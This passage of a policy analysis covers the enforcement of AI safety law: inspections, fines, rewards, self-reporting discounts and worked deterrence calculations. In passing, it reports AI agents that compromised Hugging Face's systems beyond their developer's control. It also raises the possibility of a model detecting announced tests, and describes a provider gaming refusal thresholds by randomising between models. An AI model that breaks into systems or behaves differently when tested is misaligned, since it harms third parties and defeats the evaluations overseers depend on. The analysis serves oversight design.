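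Every developer in the table would still have to give up any profit from the violation, compensate its victims and repair the fault. The regulator could still halt a dangerous experiment. A company that broke the rule deliberately, or reported the same kind of failure a third time without fixing the cause, would lose the discount.

Compensation claims will discourage some companies from reporting their failures, as the earlier calculation showed. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by barring private plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, while still letting them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. This protection would be much narrower than the safe harbour in the Illinois bill, which would protect a developer from liability for the harm itself.

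Developers should also have to warn victims directly, within a day or two of discovering that a model has entered the victims' systems. The regulator can keep an initial report confidential while it investigates, but a hospital or a government agency can't protect its data from an intrusion it doesn't know about.

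## Combine the tools for a handful of AI companies

A regulator has to set inspections, fines, rewards and self-reporting discounts together, because each one changes how well the others work. The best combination also depends on how much of the evidence from factories and building sites applies to companies that train AI models.

### How well the evidence transfers

Because there are so few frontier developers, the evidence for enforcement ladders, which need repeated contact between regulators and companies, applies more strongly to them. So does the evidence that fining one company affects the others. But officials can't use thousands of past cases to work out where to look, as OSHA could.

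With so few companies, almost every failure will look isolated. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure, because no system of governance can prevent every risk. When a company has followed the regulator's guidance, an absolute duty also tends to become a duty of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but still excuses some failures. A regulator could resist this by publishing a schedule of penalties before its first case.

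The evidence that small fines work is weaker for AI developers because they can gain so much from speed. A paper mill that exceeds its discharge limit for a month saves a little on treatment, while a developer that launches four weeks early might gain $200 million. In the race model by Han and colleagues, the results stayed much the same when unsafe developers risked being caught and losing everything they had earned in that round. The prize for winning was so much larger than a round's earnings that only the developers' speeds and the risk of disaster mattered. This is a reason to prefer penalties that delay a company.

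The profit motive can also favour safety, as it did in the American nuclear industry. Around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned the market price for electricity instead of a regulated price based on their costs. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared these reactors with the unsold ones before and after the sales. Safety improved, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would cut corners. The sold reactors had fewer fires and fewer unplanned changes in power, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

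Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because a safety incident could shut a reactor for a long time and cost them profit. This explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. A reactor's owner makes money by keeping it running, whereas a developer can make money by launching first, so AI developers will have a profit motive for safety only if an unsafe launch is likely to lead to a long halt. Hausman also warns that the owner of a plant about to close might skip repairs. A developer that is running out of money also has little future profit to protect and probably needs closer inspection.

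Most of the workplace studies counted injuries, but measures that reduce frequent small accidents may not prevent rare disasters. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP's injury rates had been improving, and an independent panel concluded that the company had "mistakenly interpreted" this as a sign that its refineries were acceptably safe, according to CBS News. BP's internal auditors had concentrated on legal compliance, according to a Department of Energy safety advisory (2007). Nobody had repaired the broken alarms and gauges that could have warned the operators.

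An inspector at Texas City would have learned more about the risk of an explosion from the broken gauges than from the injury log, so the 9% fall in injuries after OSHA inspections is weak evidence that inspections would prevent an AI catastrophe. The explosion strengthens the case for penalising inadequate precautions, such as a badly isolated test environment, before anyone is hurt.

AI regulators also lack an agreed measure of risk because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science. This makes Gujarat's bonuses for accurate auditors harder to copy.

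Companies can also exploit a badly chosen measure. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) shows mathematically that a provider can get around some requirements by randomising. Suppose a law requires a model to refuse at least 70% of dangerous requests in every category. One version of a model refuses 95% of requests about biological weapons but only 55% of those about cyberattacks, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A company that sends each request to one of them at random will refuse 75% in both categories and pass, even though a user could repeat a request until the weaker version answered. Large automatic fines or rewards based on a test score are therefore riskier for AI than for wastewater.

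The rules may go out of date quickly. Bommasani and colleagues note that Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959 and the American government required belts in new cars in 1968. AI developers can release several generations of models in much less time. SB 53 was only seven months old when the Hugging Face hack happened, and its reporting rules didn't cover the hack. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but legislators removed that power.

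This makes the evidence from fines for exceeding fixed limits less relevant to AI companies, since plants usually had years to learn what a limit meant. It also gives more weight to Burby and Paterson's finding that cooperation helps most when a rule sets a goal and leaves the method to the company.

Developers can also avoid a strict regulator more easily than a factory can. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have sometimes released new models late in those markets or not at all. Regulation is only one possible reason, but a government that sets very high penalties could lose access to a model and still face the danger from its use elsewhere. The American studies of federal fines and inspections provide little evidence on this, because a factory that moved to another state would still have faced federal law.

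Lobbying can weaken a law or strengthen it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost some of its safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Constantin notes that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked for a stronger version after the hack. The companies will soon have another bill to lobby on, because California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced one to slow AI development with "speed limits" (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

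A company may want regulation if it also binds others. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. Some weak rules for the second company lead the first to cut its safety spending and rely on the second to meet the minimum, which makes the product less safe than it would be with no rules. Well-chosen minimum standards can improve safety and leave both companies better off, because each can count on the other to do its share. This supports placing duties on frontier developers themselves, as the state laws do.

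### When AI does the compliance work

AI may soon make it much cheaper for companies to comply. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to test other models, watch for incidents, write the required reports and correspond with regulators. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both think cheaper compliance would ease the tradeoff between safety and innovation.

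Law professor Paul Ohm goes further and expects the cost of complying with most regulations to fall almost to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of that cost to remain. Some tests need human testers, data centres need physical security, and AI can't shorten a waiting period set by law.

Cheaper compliance weakens the objection that frequent checks would cost too much. But most of the gain in the $200 million example came from launching early, so faster testing would help more than cheaper paperwork. If AI cut testing from four weeks to one, a developer would gain about $50 million by skipping it, and a much smaller fine would deter that. Regulators would also have to allow shorter testing periods, including for outside evaluators, for whom the EU's Code of Practice recommends twenty business days.

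AI will also make symbolic compliance easier. If a company can produce a polished 200-page safety framework in an afternoon, publishing one shows very little about how much effort it puts into safety, so indicators such as delayed launches become more important.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", which would delay a law until AI could do most of the work of complying with it. In their example, a law on models that help people engineer pathogens would take effect once an official found a tool that could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with error rates of at most 1%. This could spare small companies a heavy burden, but O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous models might arrive before the tool. Frontier developers can afford to comply now, so there is little reason to delay such laws for them.

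They also suggest that companies properly using an approved tool could face fewer inspections, or that courts could presume they had complied unless the regulator proved otherwise. A company that fed the tool misleading information would lose this protection, but the regulator would need inspections to discover the deception, so fewer inspections would be the wrong reward. It would be better to use automation to help the regulator's small staff search logs, provided the AI did not come from the company under inspection.

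### One design in numbers

California's pesticide regulator fines farms that break the law and helps them adopt safer pest control. Bommasani and colleagues present this as a success for combining rewards with punishments, though they do not measure how much either contributes. A simple calculation shows how the two might work together for AI.

The figures here are invented and in millions of dollars. Suppose a developer gains 200 by skipping a test. The fine for skipping it is 500, and the government pays a reward of 100 to every developer unless it detects a violation. The chance of detection and punishment is *p*.

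A developer that skips the test keeps the 200 but has a probability *p* of paying the fine and losing the reward, which together cost it 600. Compliance therefore pays when the expected loss from skipping the test, *p* × 600, is at least 200, which requires *p* to be at least one in three. The table gives this expected loss.

| Design | *p* = 25% | *p* = 40% | *p* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 500 only | 125 | 200 | 500 |
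| Reward of 100 only | 25 | 40 | 100 |
| Fine and reward | 150 | 240 | 600 |

If the regulator catches 25% of violations, even the fine and reward combined fail to deter them. At 40%, a developer's expected loss from the combination exceeds its gain from a violation by 40, while the expected fine alone only equals that gain. The reward alone fails even if the regulator catches every violation, because a developer would give up 100 to gain 200.

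A regulator would have a 40% chance of penalizing a violation if it examined every release, noticed half of the violations and won a penalty in 80% of those cases. California is probably a long way from this. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state's maximum fine is also $1 million, rather than $500 million. If a penalized developer paid that fine and lost the $100 million reward, its expected loss at 40% would be about $40 million. The EU could impose a $500 million fine only on a developer with yearly turnover of about $17 billion or more.

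The reward adds 40 to the expected loss but costs the government 100 for every developer that complies. A fine of 600 would have the same effect and cost taxpayers nothing, so a cash reward makes sense mainly when legislators won't raise the maximum fine. Instead of paying cash, the government could evaluate a developer's next model two weeks sooner, which would be worth about 100 to the developer.

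Alternatively, the developer could deposit 100 with the regulator and lose it if the regulator detects a violation. The regulator would already hold the money, so it could collect at least that much even if the developer later went bankrupt.

### Adding a discount for confession

Suppose a developer that reports its own violation pays 40% of the fine, or 200, and keeps the reward. Once it has skipped the test, staying silent carries a 40% chance of detection and an expected loss of 240, so it confesses and pays 200. The regulator learns about the violation, but the developer knew about the discount before it skipped the test, so the expected penalty for skipping falls from 240 to 200. The developer also gains 200 by skipping the test, so the penalty no longer exceeds the gain.

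If the share were raised to 44%, a developer that confessed would pay 220. It would still prefer confessing to staying silent, and it would lose 20 overall by breaking the rule. But the payment must be between 200 and 240, and a regulator that had to guess both the developer's gain and its chance of being caught could easily miss that range.

Taking away the developer's profit as well widens the range. Staying silent would then cost 40% of 800, or 320. A developer that confessed would give up its gain of 200 and pay 20% of the fine, or 100, for a total of 300. It would therefore still confess, and breaking the rule would leave it 100 worse off. This depends on the larger discount, because if the developer had to pay 40% of the fine on top of its profit, confession would cost 400 and it would stay silent. Proving the size of the profit would still be difficult.

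### Which assumptions matter most

The next table makes each assumption a quarter worse in turn, starting from the version without a discount.

| Change | Expected loss from skipping the test | Gain from skipping it | Does the design still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 200 | Yes, by 40 |
| Chance of punishment falls from 40% to 30% | 180 | 200 | No, short by 20 |
| Fine falls from 500 to 375 | 190 | 200 | No, short by 10 |
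| Gain rises from 200 to 250 | 240 | 250 | No, short by 10 |
| Reward falls from 100 to 75 | 230 | 200 | Yes, by 30 |

The chance of punishment matters most because it affects both the fine and the reward, while the size of the reward matters least. The design would fail if courts usually imposed half the maximum fine, which would reduce the expected loss from 240 to 140. It would also fail with a three-year delay, which would reduce the expected loss to about 180 at a discount rate of 10% a year.

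The regulator knows least about the chance of punishment and a company's gain from a violation. It can publish the fine, but it may never learn whether a four-week lead was worth 50 or 1,000 to a particular company. It should therefore aim for an expected loss well above the likely gain. If it noticed 75% of violations instead of 50%, the chance of punishment would rise to 60% and the expected loss to 360.

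Mistaken penalties can sharply weaken deterrence. Suppose the regulator also punishes one compliant developer in ten by mistake. Skipping the test then raises the chance of punishment by only 30 percentage points, from 10% to 40%, and the extra expected loss is 180. The design then fails, even though the regulator catches as many violations as before. A fair appeals process therefore improves deterrence, provided it lets off few guilty companies.

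### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that a developer chooses whether to break the rule. But staff may skip a test because two teams each thought the other had run it. If the developer keeps poor records, its chance of being caught might be only 25%. Staying silent would then cost it 150 on average, while confessing under the original discount would cost 200, so it would have no financial reason to report an honest mistake. It would also have little reason to improve its records, because that would make detection more likely and raise the average cost of staying silent.

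A lower penalty for honest mistakes would bring in more of these reports, but deliberate violators would also claim they had made honest mistakes. The regulator would need messages and logs from the time of the violation to tell the two apart, so the law would have to require developers to keep them.

The calculation also leaves out the opinions of the developer's staff. An engineer may spend a weekend testing a model because she is worried about it. A large fine could strengthen her argument for delaying a launch, or it could lead executives to hand her work to the legal department. The evidence from nursing homes suggests that inspectors should treat her with respect, but there is no sensible way to put a dollar value on doing so.

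Publicity could add to the expected penalty. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulates populations of developers and users, and finds that media coverage of misconduct can lead developers to make safer products. Coverage doesn't have this effect when it is unreliable, or when following the news or making products safe costs too much. Bad publicity also doesn't deter carelessness if careful developers are just as likely to receive it.

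Finally, the calculation shows whether a developer will follow the rules, but not whether they are good rules.

### How to judge the first two years

Two years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that a regulatory regime works. If the chance of a catastrophe without regulation were 1% a year, there would still be a 98% chance of getting through two years without one. The regulator therefore has to measure how developers behave, and it needs to start before the rules take effect. New York's and Illinois's laws apply from January 2027, which leaves only a few weeks to record developers' behavior without them.

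The regulator can test some measures by introducing them at different times for different developers. Comparing states won't help much, because the same few companies sell the same models in all of them. Suppose the regulator covers eight companies and randomly chooses four to receive weekly unannounced checks of their logs for the first six months. If the checks did nothing, the chance that each of those four would do better than every one of the other four would be one in seventy. A large effect would therefore be visible even with eight companies, but a moderate one might not be.

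The four waiting companies might also improve because they know the checks are coming, which would make the effect look smaller. The regulator should delay only extra checks, because leaving half the industry without basic protections for the sake of an experiment would be irresponsible.

Inspectors could also choose their weeks at random and later use the logs to compare inspected and uninspected weeks at the same company. If staff answer safety alarms within an hour while inspectors are in the building but take two days otherwise, they are responding faster because inspectors are there. Eight companies over two years would provide 832 weeks of records, though weeks at the same company are too similar to count as separate cases.

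Evaluators can compare announced and unannounced tests by randomly splitting a pool of new questions between them. Suppose a model refuses 98% of 1,000 dangerous requests in the announced test and 90% of another 1,000 sent through ordinary customer accounts. The gap of 8 percentage points is far larger than the margin of error of about 2 points, and the model answered five times as many dangerous requests through customer accounts as in the announced test. The regulator should then ask whether the company supplied a different version or the model detected the test.

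The regulator also needs to estimate how many violations its inspectors miss. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) used more than a thousand nuclear inspections to study undetected violations and differences in inspectors' detection rates. An AI regulator will have too few inspections to use the same method, but it can send two teams to review the same records separately.

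If one team finds 20 violations, a second team finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's violations. If it also found half of all violations, there are about 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so they probably missed about five. They could have missed many more if some violations were hard for both teams to see.

Near misses can also be used to check the inspectors. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) recommended that the American nuclear regulator ask after every near miss whether its routine inspections could and should have found the problem sooner. Many of the near misses the Union examined involved faults that had existed for years, sometimes decades.

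The Hugging Face hack would be a good case for such a review. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents were already communicating through a software-storage system in unexpected ways in May, then compromised the system and caused an outage in early July. A reviewer could ask whether an inspector reading the June logs would have noticed.

Some warning signs don't need an experiment, but each can also have an innocent explanation.

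| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every safety score is perfect | The tests have become too easy | Use harder, unfamiliar tests, and plant faults to see whether evaluators find them |
| Safety frameworks become vaguer | The company removed outdated tests | Count the promises that an outsider could verify in each version, and ask what replaced those that disappeared |
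| Outsiders find incidents first | More researchers are looking for them | Compare dated messages from the company and the outsider, and track the share over time |
| Companies report late paperwork but few serious failures | Serious failures are rare | Have a second team search the logs of a randomly chosen month |

It can be hard to establish who noticed an incident first. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew which AI model was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had done it (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI's technical report says that the company detected the unexpected behaviour and investigated, while California's complaint says that the company learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. These accounts could both be true if OpenAI noticed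 something odd before it understood that its agents had broken into another company.

The regulator should decide in advance which results would make it change the regime, and publish those criteria so that neither officials nor companies can reinterpret the results later. In the worked example, the regulator planned on inspectors noticing half of all violations. If it estimates from the double reviews that they notice only 30%, the chance of punishment is 24% and the expected loss is 144, well short of 200. The regulator would then have to raise the fine from 500 to more than 733, or improve its inspections until they noticed at least 42% of violations.
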